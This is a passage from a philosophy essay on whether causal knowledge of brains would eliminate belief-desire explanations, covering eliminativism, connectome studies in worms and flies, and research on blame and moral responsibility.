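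Kim's standard may also exclude far more than beliefs. Nerve cells depend on molecules much as beliefs depend on nerve cells. If a sufficient cause at a lower level always ruled out causes at higher levels, physics would leave nothing for neuroscience to explain. Eronen makes this point about monetary transactions and large-scale climate patterns, which would have to be identical to something at a lower level or have no effects. Anyone who defends the fallback argument with Kim's later view would therefore have to give up most mechanistic explanations too, including the one meant to replace the man's reasons.

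Raatikainen notes that Kim also claimed his argument succeeds whichever theory of causation is correct, but the table suggests otherwise. When two bullets from a firing squad hit a prisoner, each would have killed him without the other. The man's belief and his neural state N1 are not separate in that way, since nobody could remove the belief and leave N1 in place. If a cause is something one could change to change the effect, both can cause his climb without coincidence.

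The third premise of the fallback argument therefore fails as a general rule, although it holds for some explanations. If the technician controls the man's legs, or if the man would climb whatever he believed about his hat, his reasons do not explain the climb and the neighbours should withdraw their account. Even with nobody interfering, N1 to N4 might have led to four unrelated acts, with only N1 sending him up the ladder. Changing his belief would then have stopped him no better than changing N1 at random. Neuroscientists would have to find out whether people's brains are organised more like the table or more like this alternative. Researchers can investigate the same question in language models by changing the models' internal states directly.

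## What full causal data on brains would do to belief and desire

Anyone who asks whether a man's belief made him climb a ladder assumes that the man has beliefs. Eliminativists expect a mature science of the brain to show that nobody does. Lycan remarks that no one accepts this view without qualification, though Paul and Patricia Churchland, and at times Stich, have thought it probably true. If eliminativists are right, causal knowledge will show that intentional descriptions were always false, as well as giving people an alternative to them.

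### Churchland's case

The standard argument for eliminativism comes from Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*. It has five steps:

1. People's everyday understanding of one another, or "folk psychology", is a theory about what goes on inside them.
2. Like any such theory, it could be false.
3. It leaves a great deal unexplained, has hardly improved in 2,500 years, and does not fit with the sciences that are starting to explain behaviour.
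4. When scientists replace a theory this bad, they usually cannot match its basic concepts to those of the new one, and conclude that the things it described do not exist.
5. Folk psychology is therefore a serious candidate for elimination, and beliefs and desires may go with it.

To support the first step, Churchland compares the laws of folk psychology with those of physics. If a body has mass *m* and a force *f* acts on it, it accelerates at *f*/*m*. If someone fears that *p*, she wants it not to be the case that *p*. The first law relies on relations between numbers and the second on relations between propositions, but otherwise they have the same form. Churchland concludes that the aboutness of beliefs is a feature of the theory's concepts, not a mystery of nature. He also thinks introspection can't protect the theory, because people who feel certain that they have beliefs may be as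 wrong as those who once felt certain that they saw the sky revolve around the earth.

Paul Churchland lists mental illness, sleep, memory and the ability to catch a ball on the run among the things that folk psychology fails to explain. He considers learning an especially hard case because folk psychology treats learning as storing and handling propositions, but infants must first learn how to handle propositions.

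Much of this list shows only that folk psychology is incomplete. A theory can fail to explain sleep and still be right about why someone set an alarm clock. Failures to explain what people do are more damaging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) reports a recent argument by Peter Carruthers that beliefs and desires explain habits, fast skilled performances and many emotional reactions poorly. If he is right, people use beliefs and desires to explain too much, but such explanations may still be right for someone who plans a journey.

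Churchland writes that the history of folk psychology is one of "retreat, infertility, and decadence". He argues that people once thought the wind could be angry and the moon jealous, and that they now explain human behaviour hardly better than Sophocles did. Like Bakker's similar argument from history, this one faces the difficulty that the abandoned explanations predicted badly, while those of human behaviour often predict well. The charge of stagnation is also too strong, because in the twentieth century decision theorists represented beliefs as probabilities and desires as utilities, and economists built much of their subject on the result.

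Churchland's main objection to folk psychology is that it fits poorly with other sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience form a single developing account of human beings, and he sees no prospect of finding beliefs in it. But a science can leave out everyday things without showing that they do not exist. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* gives the example of tables and chairs, which exist even though physicists have no use for those categories.

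Functionalists define a belief by its causes and effects, so that creatures with different brains can share it. They conclude that no theory of one kind of brain could replace the concept. Churchland replies that the same argument could defend alchemy, phlogiston or the four humours. Alchemists explained the properties of metals by spirits such as "mercury" and "sulphur". An alchemist could have said that being "ensouled by mercury" just means being disposed to shine, to melt when heated and so on, and that chemistry could therefore never replace his theory.

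Churchland's alchemy story shows that a theory can define its terms functionally and still be bad. But he also says that alchemists owed their practical success mainly to skills they had learned as apprentices, and little to the theory. By contrast, when Mrs Gardner's neighbour predicts that a car will bring two people and a bottle of wine, she relies on what she thinks the caller wants and believes, and has no other basis for the prediction.

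### What might replace beliefs

Churchland describes three imaginary futures to show that people could live without folk psychology. In the first, neuroscientists describe the brain's states as solids in a space of four or five dimensions, with laws for how they move and interact. A sentence that someone sincerely asserts is a one-dimensional projection of such a solid, like a shadow on a wall. It carries enough information about the speaker's state for conversation, but these laws don't apply to anything with the form of a sentence. In the second, people use this knowledge to build a better language that has nothing like true and false sentences, and the old languages die out.

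In the third future Churchland imagines, people communicate without language. Some 200 million nerve fibres carry information between the two halves of the brain. Even at one bit a second each, they would carry 200 million bits a second, whereas spoken English carries fewer than 500. Churchland imagines transmitters that connect separate brains in this way, at 400,000 times the speed of speech. People would then understand one another through the kind of exchange that now takes place between the two halves of one brain.

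These stories make elimination imaginable, as Churchland intended, but they are not evidence that it will happen. The first also gives less reason to eliminate belief than he suggests. If the projections carry enough information to predict what people will do, they may pick out real patterns in Dennett's sense, even though the exact laws concern something else.

### Rosenberg and the rats

Alex Rosenberg argues that neuroscientists have already made the discovery Churchland expected. He rejects what he calls the theory of mind. *Self-Defeat, Inconsistency, and the Debunking of Science* (van Woudenberg, 2020) summarises this theory as the platitudes that people have beliefs, wants, sensations and emotions, and that they act on their beliefs to get what they want.

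Rosenberg's *Is Neuroscience a Bigger Threat than Artificial Intelligence?* relies on research that won Nobel Prizes in 2000 and 2014. Eric Kandel identified the mechanism by which nerve circuits learn. John O'Keefe, May-Britt Moser and Edvard Moser found circuits in rats whose firing varies with the animal's location, direction and speed. Researchers can use this firing to locate a rat without looking at it.

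Rosenberg argues that an animal can act on a belief only if the belief has the right content, so that a belief about where the food is can combine with a desire for food. But nerve cells fire in the same way all over the brain. A circuit that records location differs from one that records smells only in its place in the chain of causes leading to behaviour. Researchers treat the firings in a rat's brain as a map, but neither the rat nor any part of its brain does. Rosenberg concludes that the rat's circuits have no content, and that human brains are similar enough for the same to be true of us.

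Rosenberg is right that nothing in the rat reads the map. But many philosophers think that a state gets its content from just the kind of causal role he describes. He accepts that the firing depends on where the rat is and affects where it goes next. His 2018 book, *How History Gets Things Wrong*, argues against such theories of content, according to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. But those arguments are philosophical, and the recordings from rats do not settle them.

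The review also argues that Rosenberg undermines his own position, because if nothing has meaning, neither his sentences nor a neuroscientist's can be true. Churchland had answered an earlier version of this charge, which held that denying beliefs is meaningless unless the denial expresses a belief. He replied that the charge assumes the theory of meaning that eliminativists reject. He illustrated this with an example from Patricia Churchland, in which a defender of "vital spirit" tells a sceptic that if it did not exist, the sceptic would be dead and his words meaningless.

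This reply is fair if some other account of meaning is possible. Churchland expects to find one, whereas Rosenberg calls meaning a useful fiction. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that words could get their meaning from social norms, without any content in individual brains. That would allow science to be true and people to have good reasons for what they do.

### Networks without separate beliefs

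Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, give eliminativists a more precise argument. They claim that if a certain kind of neural network turns out to be the right model of human memory, there are no beliefs. They take no position on whether that model is right.

A better theory can keep the things the old one described. Copernicus corrected Ptolemy's account of the planets without denying that planets exist, whereas chemists concluded that phlogiston had never existed. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for telling such cases apart. They consider it a judgment call that depends on how much the new theory's objects differ from the old one's. Lycan, whom they quote, is willing to give up large parts of what people say about belief and still call whatever scientists find "belief".

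They therefore have to show that the networks contain nothing like a belief. They argue that folk psychology treats beliefs as separate states, each with its own meaning and effects. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel where the butler claims to have stayed is closed, and that the train the butler claims to have taken is not running. Either belief could lead Clouseau to conclude that the butler is lying, and people assume there is a fact about which one did.

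The researchers trained a small network to judge sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Training adjusted 68 connection strengths and five other settings until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly judged two sentences it had not been trained on, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false).

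Nearly every answer depends on many of the 73 numbers, and each number affects many answers. No part of the network stores "Dogs have fur", so Ramsey and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask whether that information played a role in a particular answer. They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", and the numbers differed throughout. Both networks classify "Dogs have fur" as true, but they share no feature of their units and connections that explains why.

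One could instead identify a belief with the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network receives a sentence. The researchers object that such patterns last only a moment, while a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials. One could also identify the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern. But the same numbers produce all these dispositions, so it is hard to see how one could be active while another is idle, as Clouseau's two beliefs can be.

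The paper concedes that the network might store sentences separately in some unnoticed way, and that finding such a code would seriously undermine its argument. With 73 adjustable numbers and only sixteen answers, a researcher might well find a combined change that reverses one answer and leaves the rest alone. The network could then forget one thing at a time, like Henry, although no single connection held the memory. Clouseau's case would remain harder. If he would have reached the same conclusion from his belief about the hotel, removing his belief about the train would not show whether he had used it. Researchers now look for codes of this kind in language models.

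### Fodor's prediction

The philosopher Jerry Fodor expected science to confirm that beliefs exist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*, he held that thinking is computation on mental representations that exist physically in the brain and are structured much like sentences.

Suppose a traveller believes that if there is snow in the mountains, her train will be late, and then hears that there is snow. On Fodor's view, her brain contains one representation with the form "if A, then B" and acquires another with the form "A". A mechanism that responds only to their form, not their meaning, produces "B", the belief that the train will be late. Its steps still follow the logic of what the representations mean. Someone who traced the mechanism would learn how her beliefs work and would have no reason to stop mentioning them.

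Fodor and Churchland disagree about what researchers will find, but both think that when we talk about beliefs, we make a claim about the inside of the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a heavy-duty commitment and contrasts it with light-duty views such as Dennett's. Stich describes Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, that act like a woman called Mary. Ruth's program works just as Mary's mind does, while Sally's produces the same actions by a quite different method, with different delays and errors. Dennett ascribes all of Mary's beliefs to both robots. On his view, someone whose brain was organised like the networks of Ramsey and colleagues could still have beliefs.

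Researchers could test Fodor's view one belief at a time. Suppose they tell people that the car keys are in the refrigerator and trace what changes in their brains. If Fodor is right, they should find one lasting state that leads people to open the refrigerator when they want to drive, to answer a friend who asks about the keys, and to be surprised if the keys are gone. If each of these responses depended on a separate change, there would be no single state to call the belief. Dennett could still say that people had beliefs in either case, since they would behave the same way.

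### Where content explains something

If the mechanism in Fodor's theory responds only to the form of representations, it would work the same way whatever they were about, so their content may explain nothing. Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, concludes that this is true of some mental processes but not others.

Fodor called a process encapsulated if only a limited range of information can affect its result. The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who have measured them and know they are equal, because this knowledge does not affect the process that produces the illusion. Knoll thinks researchers can explain many such processes, including the early stages of perception, as computations on states whose content does not matter. In these cases, he follows the rule that an explanation should leave out intentional properties if it is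 just as good without them.

Other processes are "isotropic", meaning that anything a person knows might affect the result. The traveller might conclude that her train will be late from a weather report, a friend's message or an empty platform, and might change her mind on learning that the report was a day old. Her belief has no fixed set of causes, and its links to her other beliefs keep changing. Knoll argues that in such cases we need content to say which state we mean. We also need it to say what would happen in other circumstances, for example that she would stay at home if she learned of the delay in a different way.

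On this view, causal knowledge will replace intentional description in early vision before it does in planning, where it may never do so. Knoll leaves open the possibility that states in early vision have content, since content that is irrelevant to one process may matter to another. He also thinks that specialised systems are not always encapsulated. He argues that the system that processes speech sounds is specialised, yet has states that we must identify by their content.

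### A chip with no hidden parts

No one has anything like complete causal data on a human brain, but Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, had such data on a computer chip. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, in an Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip, traced the connections of all its 3,510 transistors and written an exact simulation. Jonas and Kording could therefore predict every voltage while the chip started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

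"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" treated data from a chip running three video games as neuroscientists treat recordings from brains. Its first test was to disable transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Some transistors stopped only one game, but it would be a mistake to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor", because they perform simple operations that any program might use.

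Other methods gave similarly misleading results. The activity of some transistors varied closely with the brightness of the last dot on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical test for influence correctly found that the chip's registers, which hold numbers, affect its accumulator, which holds results, but it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. An analysis of all the transistors together picked out the clock signal, but not how the chip processes information.

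Engineers already know how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out with circuits that add or compare numbers, and stores the result. This account hardly mentions individual transistors. Jonas and Kording had all the physical facts and could predict the chip's behaviour perfectly, yet their methods did not lead them to this account. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* uses their result to argue that it is hard to work out the processes that govern behaviour by examining the parts that carry them out.

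The result supports functional description more than intentional description, because an engineer explaining the chip has to mention adders and registers but not beliefs. The result also depends on the methods. Jonas and Kording point out that disabling transistors would have told them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, and better methods might recover the engineers' account from the same data. Even that account would not explain why an ape throws barrels in one game and aliens descend in another, since the chip is the same in both. Explaining that difference requires looking at the program, which is not part of the chip's wiring.

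### The worm's wiring diagram

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* was the first animal with a nearly complete wiring diagram of its nervous system, or connectome. *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* reports that hermaphrodites have 302 neurons and males have 385, and that researchers cannot predict from the connections between them how the whole system produces behaviour. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* had earlier suggested that a wiring diagram is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be enough.

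Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how much the diagram can predict. They used light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms and recorded how the others responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, activating the first neuron reliably affected the second.

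They then activated the same neurons in a simulation based on the wiring diagram. Pairs that responded strongly in the simulation also tended to respond more strongly in the worms, but the simulation predicted the size of the responses less accurately than guessing the average for every pair. The fit remained poor even after they adjusted the strength of each connection to match their measurements.

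Part of the explanation is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells the neurons aren't connected to. One neuron, AFD, has the machinery to inhibit another, AIY, but excites it by releasing such a chemical. The wiring diagram predicted responses somewhat better in mutant worms in which this kind of signalling is defective. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of these "wireless" signals.

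A defender of the fallback argument can fairly reply that the wiring diagram was never complete causal knowledge. The new measurements predicted the worms' spontaneous brain activity better than models based on anatomy did, but they did not predict behaviour, because the worms could not move. Randi and colleagues still describe the neurons in functional terms. They call some cells sensory and link others to moving backwards, turning or laying eggs, but they do not mention what a worm wants or believes.

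### Simulating a fly

The fruit fly has a much larger brain. In 2024, the international group FlyWire published the wiring diagram of an adult female's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and his colleagues used it in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024) to simulate almost the whole brain. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total is high enough.

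When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons would make the fly extend its mouthparts, and experiments on living flies confirmed this. The contrast with the worm is smaller than it looks, because Shiu's team tested particular circuits for feeding and grooming, not the responses of every pair of neurons. Their model also leaves out wireless signals and internal states such as hunger, so it cannot predict whether a fly that has just eaten will eat again.

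Another simulation relied more on functional description. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system. They knew how the cells are connected but not how each one responds to its inputs. They assumed that the circuit's purpose was to detect motion, and adjusted the unknown values until the model did this well. The model's predictions agreed with measurements of real cells from 26 earlier studies.

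Here, a description of what the circuit is for helped researchers fill in causes they had not measured. This reverses the order in the fallback argument, where people describe purposes only until they find the causes. Direct measurements of every cell would have made the assumption about motion unnecessary for predicting the cells' activity, but they would not by themselves show that the circuit's job is to detect motion.

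But detecting motion is a function of a circuit, not a belief of the fly's, and Knoll expects content to explain least in early vision. In 2025, other teams released diagrams showing how a fly's brain connects to the nerve cord that drives its legs and wings, which should make it easier to trace whole actions from their causes. However, Churchland and Fodor disagree mainly about creatures that can draw on almost anything they know, as the traveller does when she decides whether to leave for the station. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mammalian brain in this much detail.

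## Blame and responsibility when causes are known

Tracing every step of the traveller's decision about when to leave for the station would not answer everything people ask about her. If she promised to meet a friend and then stayed at home, the friend will want to know whether she forgot, was ill or didn't care, so that he can decide whether to be angry with her. He doesn't need to predict her movements, because he already knows she stayed at home. People use intentional descriptions to blame, forgive and advise one another as well as to predict behaviour, and causal knowledge might affect these uses differently.

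### The student once called lazy

Bakker thinks causal knowledge is already ending judgements of character. He told Krašovec and Bauer that in his day, people could call a student who did badly lazy or misguided. Many such students now come to class with special arrangements based on what researchers know about the mechanisms behind their behaviour. He thinks people follow a simple rule in such cases: if an action has a causal explanation in the brain, it was not intentional, so nobody should judge the person's character by it. He expects moral judgement to become harder as these explanations multiply, and eventually impossible, though he calls this a "simplistic toy model".

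Suppose a boy has not handed in any of his last five essays, and his teacher concludes that he would rather do nothing. A psychologist then finds that he has an attention disorder. He starts every essay but loses track of it within minutes. The teacher stops calling him lazy, but she still describes him in terms of what he wants. She now thinks he wanted to finish the essays. If she gives him extra time, she does so because she expects him to use it to write.

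The diagnosis therefore overturned a judgement of the boy's character by correcting a belief about his desires. Under Bakker's rule, the teacher would instead conclude that the boy had no relevant intentions. People may sometimes reason that way, but Bakker's example can be explained without assuming that they do.

### Strawson's two attitudes

Peter Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), the best-known account of what happens when people stop blaming someone, contrasts two attitudes. People who take the participant attitude towards someone are involved with him as a person, so they care whether he shows them goodwill, contempt or indifference. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of malice, but you will resent only the malice. People who take the objective attitude see someone as a case to manage, treat, train or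 avoid. They may fear or pity him, but they cannot resent him or be grateful to him.

Strawson also distinguished two groups of excuses. "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" remove resentment about one injury, but leave the person as responsible as anyone else. "He's only a child" and "That's purely compulsive behaviour" encourage the objective attitude towards the person himself. A diagnosis can have either effect. The boy's teacher might excuse the missing essays and still be hurt if he was rude to her, or she might start to see everything he does as a symptom.

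The objective attitude still leaves room for intentional description. Strawson thought one could negotiate with a person while taking a wholly objective attitude towards him, but not reason with him. A negotiator has to work out what the other side wants and what it believes about the negotiator's position. So even if knowing the causes of people's behaviour ended resentment, people could still predict one another from their beliefs and desires.

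Strawson did not expect it to put an end to resentment. He considered determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes settle everything that happens, and gave four reasons why accepting it would not make people take the objective attitude towards everyone:

- Determinism does not make any of the usual excuses true of everybody. It doesn't follow from it that nobody knows what he is doing, or that everyone is deluded.
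- People are too deeply committed to ordinary relationships to give them up because of a theory. They can look at a normal adult objectively for a while, perhaps as a refuge from "the strains of involvement", but not for long.
- When people do take the objective attitude towards someone who is severely disturbed, they do so because he cannot take part in ordinary relationships. They have not first concluded that his behaviour has causes.
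- If people could choose whether to keep the participant attitude, it would be rational to decide by what human life would gain or lose. Whether determinism is true would not matter.

Strawson later gave up the first argument, as De Mesel recounts in *Taking the Straight Path* (2022). Rajendra Prasad objected in 1995 that determinism by itself might make blame inappropriate, without making any of the usual excuses true. Strawson replied that Prasad had shown "conclusively" that the argument was either invalid or question-begging. He then said directly what he thought responsibility requires. A person acts freely if nothing overwhelming compels him, he has the means and opportunity to do something else, and he knows what he is doing and chooses in light of his beliefs and preferences. Strawson saw no conflict between these conditions and every event having a cause.

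The second argument shows at most that people will not give up resentment, not that they are right to keep it. Some philosophers also think people could give up more than Strawson supposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* describes "optimistic skeptics", who argue that giving up the idea that people deserve blame would do less harm than critics fear. Strawson's third argument bears most directly on Bakker's rule, because it concerns what actually makes people stop blaming someone, which psychologists can test.

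### Greene and Cohen's forecast

Greene and Cohen (2004), in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, predicted that neuroscience would change people's sense of justice, though they agreed that it poses no threat to the law as written. This is because courts judge responsibility by asking whether a defendant had a general capacity for rational choice, meaning he could act on his beliefs to get what he wanted. The legal scholar Stephen Morse calls it the "fundamental psycholegal error" to think that an action is excused merely because it was caused. Every action has causes in the brain, and in Morse's view they excuse it only if they make the person sufficiently less rational.

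But Greene and Cohen thought that most people care whether a crime was really the offender's doing or that of his brain, genes or upbringing, as though he were separate from all of these. They illustrated this with Mr Puppet, a man whose genes and important life events are all chosen by scientists so that he will become a criminal. He commits a murder during a drug deal. He is as rational as other murderers, so the law would hold him fully responsible, but Greene and Cohen expected people to pity him more than they condemned him. They then pointed out that nobody chooses his own genes or upbringing, so Mr Puppet differs from everyone else only in that somebody planned his.

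Philosophers have used such arguments for centuries without persuading many people. Greene and Cohen thought neuroscience would succeed by making the causes of behaviour visible. "When the physical details of human action are made vivid," they wrote, "folk psychology loses its grip". They imagined a slow-motion film of the brain of someone choosing between soup and salad, with the neurons that favour soup in red and those that favour salad in blue. They expected jurors who had grown up with such films to stop asking whether a man who killed his wife in a jealous rage really deserved to suffer, and to support punishment only for its effects, such as deterring other people.

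The forecast is mainly about whether people deserve punishment, not whether they have beliefs and desires, though that sentence sounds like the fallback argument. Greene and Cohen say that Mr Puppet's own desires and beliefs produced his actions. Their reformed courts would still have to separate people the law can deter from those it can't, and a threat deters only someone who understands it and wants to avoid the penalty. Even the film relies on intentional description. Whoever colours the neurons has to know which ones favour soup, and without the colours a viewer would see only many cells firing.

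Greene and Cohen also limited their forecast to special occasions. They thought it might be impossible to see people as mechanisms in daily life, but possible when deciding what the criminal law should be. They compared this to the discovery that space is curved, which matters for planning a space launch but not for finding one's way around a grocery store.

### Causes that seem to bypass the person

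Greene and Cohen explained their forecast by supposing that people intuitively think of a mind as something that causes events without being caused. If so, learning that a decision had causes would make it seem less like the work of a mind. *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility* (Nahmias 2006) reports evidence against this view. Nahmias and three colleagues had described worlds in which earlier events determine everything, and asked hundreds of people about the agents there. Between two thirds and four fifths answered that the agents act of their own free will and are morally responsible.

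Nahmias then asked 99 students to imagine that the universe is re-created over and over with exactly the same starting conditions and laws of nature. Would a certain event happen every time?

| Event | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning strikes a particular tree | 42 | 49 | 8 |
| A woman orders vanilla ice cream, not chocolate | 36 | 52 | 11 |
| A woman decides to steal a necklace | 36 | 55 | 8 |

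The students gave similar answers about lightning and human choices. Only 9 of the 99 thought that the lightning would strike every time but that the choices might turn out differently, so most did not treat human decisions as an exception to causation.

Other experiments favour Greene and Cohen. Nichols and Knobe found that people overwhelmingly deny responsibility in a determined world when the question is abstract, but are much more willing to affirm it when the question arouses their emotions. Nahmias objects that Nichols and Knobe's wording suggested that people in such a world could not have decided otherwise under any circumstances, which determinism doesn't imply. A woman who was caused to choose vanilla might still have chosen chocolate if the causes had been different.

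Nahmias thinks people fear causes that seem to bypass the person, and withdraw responsibility when a cause seems to do so. They still hold someone responsible if his conscious deliberation and plans contribute in the right way to what he does. Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran tested this in 2007 by describing the same determinism in two ways. Some participants read that chemical reactions and neural processes completely cause people's decisions, and others read that thoughts, desires and plans completely cause them. Participants were more willing to hold people responsible when the wording was psychological.

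Nahmias and Thompson's *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* describes a technology much like Greene and Cohen's film, a lightweight cap that records all of a person's brain activity so that neuroscientists know her decisions before she does. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter found in 2014 that most participants thought a person wearing such a cap still had free will, unless the neuroscientists could also use it to control her. On this evidence, perfect prediction from the brain troubles people much less than Greene and Cohen expected. People react more strongly to control like that of Malcolm's technician, who moves a boy's legs regardless of what the boy wants.

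If Nahmias is right, a neural explanation reduces blame partly because people misunderstand it. They assume, as Malcolm did, that if neurons produced a decision, the person's reasons played no part in it. If they learned enough about the causes to give up that assumption, they might blame the person as much as before.

### Brain chemistry and bad childhoods

*Explaining Away Responsibility* (Monterosso, Royzman and Schwartz, 2005) compared physiological causes of bad behaviour, such as a chemical imbalance, with experiential ones, such as having abusive parents. College students and suburban residents read short descriptions of people who had behaved badly, each with a fact of one kind or the other that helped to explain the behaviour. The descriptions also varied in how regularly people with that background behave the same way, and in whether the threat of punishment affects the behaviour.

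Participants excused people more when the explanation was physiological. They were also more likely to call the behaviour "automatic" and less likely to mention willpower or character. How regularly the behaviour followed from the background made less difference. *Did Your Brain Make You Do It?*, by Schwartz and Monterosso, adds that participants excused someone more for a brain characteristic weakly linked to violence than for a psychological factor strongly linked to it. Participants sympathised with people who had suffered abuse, and sometimes blamed them much less, but still thought they had acted intentionally.

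This finding is the best support for Bakker's rule, because learning of a cause in the brain made people see behaviour as less intentional. It also counts against Strawson's claim that people never take a more objective view of someone merely because they have learned of a cause. But the participants applied the rule inconsistently. Abuse affects behaviour only by changing the brain, so if neural causes always excused behaviour, abuse would excuse it just as much. Schwartz and Monterosso call the mistake "naïve dualism", the belief that either intentions or physical laws bring about an act, but not both.

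They suggest asking instead how strongly the cause is linked to the behaviour. If 99% of people with some brain malfunction committed violence, we might question how responsible they were. That is a better question, but the percentage alone can't establish whether someone is responsible. Perhaps 99% of honest people would return a lost wallet, and we still give them credit for it. We also need to know whether the person would have acted differently if given a good reason to.

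Moral attitudes can influence explanations too. Cullen, in *When do circumstances excuse?*, told participants about a sexual encounter between two men. Those with stronger prejudices were much more likely to explain it by something other than the men's own agency, such as a stressful event one of them had experienced earlier that day. If people choose explanations to fit a moral view they already hold, an explanation may accompany a change in blame without causing it.

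### Judges, jurors and clinicians

*Judges are more lenient toward a psychopath when given a neuro explanation* (Jarrett, 2012) reports Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery's survey of nearly 200 American state trial judges. The judges considered the case of an imaginary psychopath, and some also received genetic and neuroscientific evidence about the causes of his condition. Those judges sentenced him to about 13 years in prison on average, compared with about 14 from the others. Both groups held him equally responsible, morally and legally.

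A reduction of one year in fourteen is much smaller than Greene and Cohen's forecast would suggest, and it has not proved reliable. When researchers repeated the experiment with German judges, the genetic evidence affected how legally responsible they thought the man was, but not the sentence they gave him or their judgments of his moral responsibility and free will. In two other studies, with 1,161 members of the public as mock jurors, neuroscientific explanations did not shorten the sentences given to a psychopathic defendant, and pictures of his brain made no difference. The explanations did lead participants to consider him less dangerous and more likely to benefit from treatment.

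Azim Shariff and his colleagues reported stronger effects in 2014. *Does Watching a Play about the Teenage Brain Affect Attitudes* describes an experiment in which some participants first read a short neurobiological account of behaviour that rejected free will. They recommended a sentence half as long as other participants did for a man who had beaten someone to death. In another study, students recommended shorter sentences after a term of introductory cognitive neuroscience, while geography students' recommendations did not change. But the students had presumably chosen their own courses, and the text about the brain denied free will outright, so neither result isolates the effect of knowing the causes. A commentary on New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) questioned whether determinism explained the results. If it did, reading about brain processes that involve chance should have a different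 effect.

A later series of similar experiments found that challenging people's belief in free will did not change how much they blamed or punished a particular offender. The results of Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) suggest why. Changing people's general beliefs about free will had no effect on their moral judgements, but changing how capable of choice a particular agent appeared had a strong effect. This fits Strawson's view that people excuse someone because of something about that person, not because of a theory about everyone. It also explains why a specific diagnosis can change a teacher's judgement when a lecture on determinism would not.

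Courts have heard more neuroscience without changing their principles. Hunter cites a finding that American criminal appeals judges discussed neurological or neuropsychological evidence almost three times as often in 2012 as in 2005. Yet a 2019 review, *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience*, concluded that no revolution had taken place, and *The Big Minority View* (2025) still describes the justice system as based on the belief that people have the power to choose.

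Knowing the causes may also reduce sympathy. Greene and Cohen quoted the proverb "to know all is to forgive all", and hoped that neuroscience would make people more compassionate. But in 2014, Lebowitz and Ahn gave practising mental health clinicians descriptions of patients with disorders such as depression and schizophrenia, and explained the symptoms by either biology or life events. The clinicians reported less empathy for the patients when the explanation was biological.

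Theriault and Young, in *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology*, distinguish seeing someone as an agent, who can plan and pursue goals, from seeing him as a being who feels pain and pleasure. People link responsibility mainly to agency, and the right to decent treatment mainly to feeling. Someone excused as insane loses responsibility but can still suffer, so others still owe him consideration. A biological explanation need not affect a patient's capacity to feel, and if it makes a clinician less sympathetic, the change reflects the clinician's attention more than the patient. Anthony Jack's finding that social and mechanical reasoning suppress each other suggests one way this loss of sympathy could happen.

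### Holding people to what they say

On the view discussed so far, people first work out what someone believes and wants, then decide whether to blame him. The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki think that ascribing beliefs and intentions to people also changes them. Suppose Anna tells Ben that she intends to repay him on Friday. If she has not paid by then, Ben will complain, and Anna will have to give him a reason or apologise. He is trying to change Anna, not simply revising his view of her intentions as he would revise a weather forecast.

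McGeer calls this the regulative side of everyday psychology. Children learn to say what they want and think, and adults correct them when their actions don't match, as when a girl says she is not hungry and then takes her brother's sandwich. Over the years, she learns to state wants and beliefs that she will act on, and to follow through on the ones she has stated. Other people can then predict her more easily, partly because she is trying to be the person they take her for.

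Zawidzki calls such processes mindshaping, and includes imitation and teaching among them. He thinks they made it possible for people to interpret one another. Any behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and desires, so an observer would be unlikely to find the right one if people had nothing in common. But people who grew up under the same expectations tend to draw similar conclusions and pursue their goals in similar ways. Bakker also thinks that intentional thinking works because people share so much background. Zawidzki adds that intentional thinking helped to produce that background.

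A railway timetable works in a similar way. Passengers use it to predict when a train will arrive, but its predictions come true largely because drivers and signallers try to keep to it. An engineer who understood every part of the locomotive would still need the timetable.

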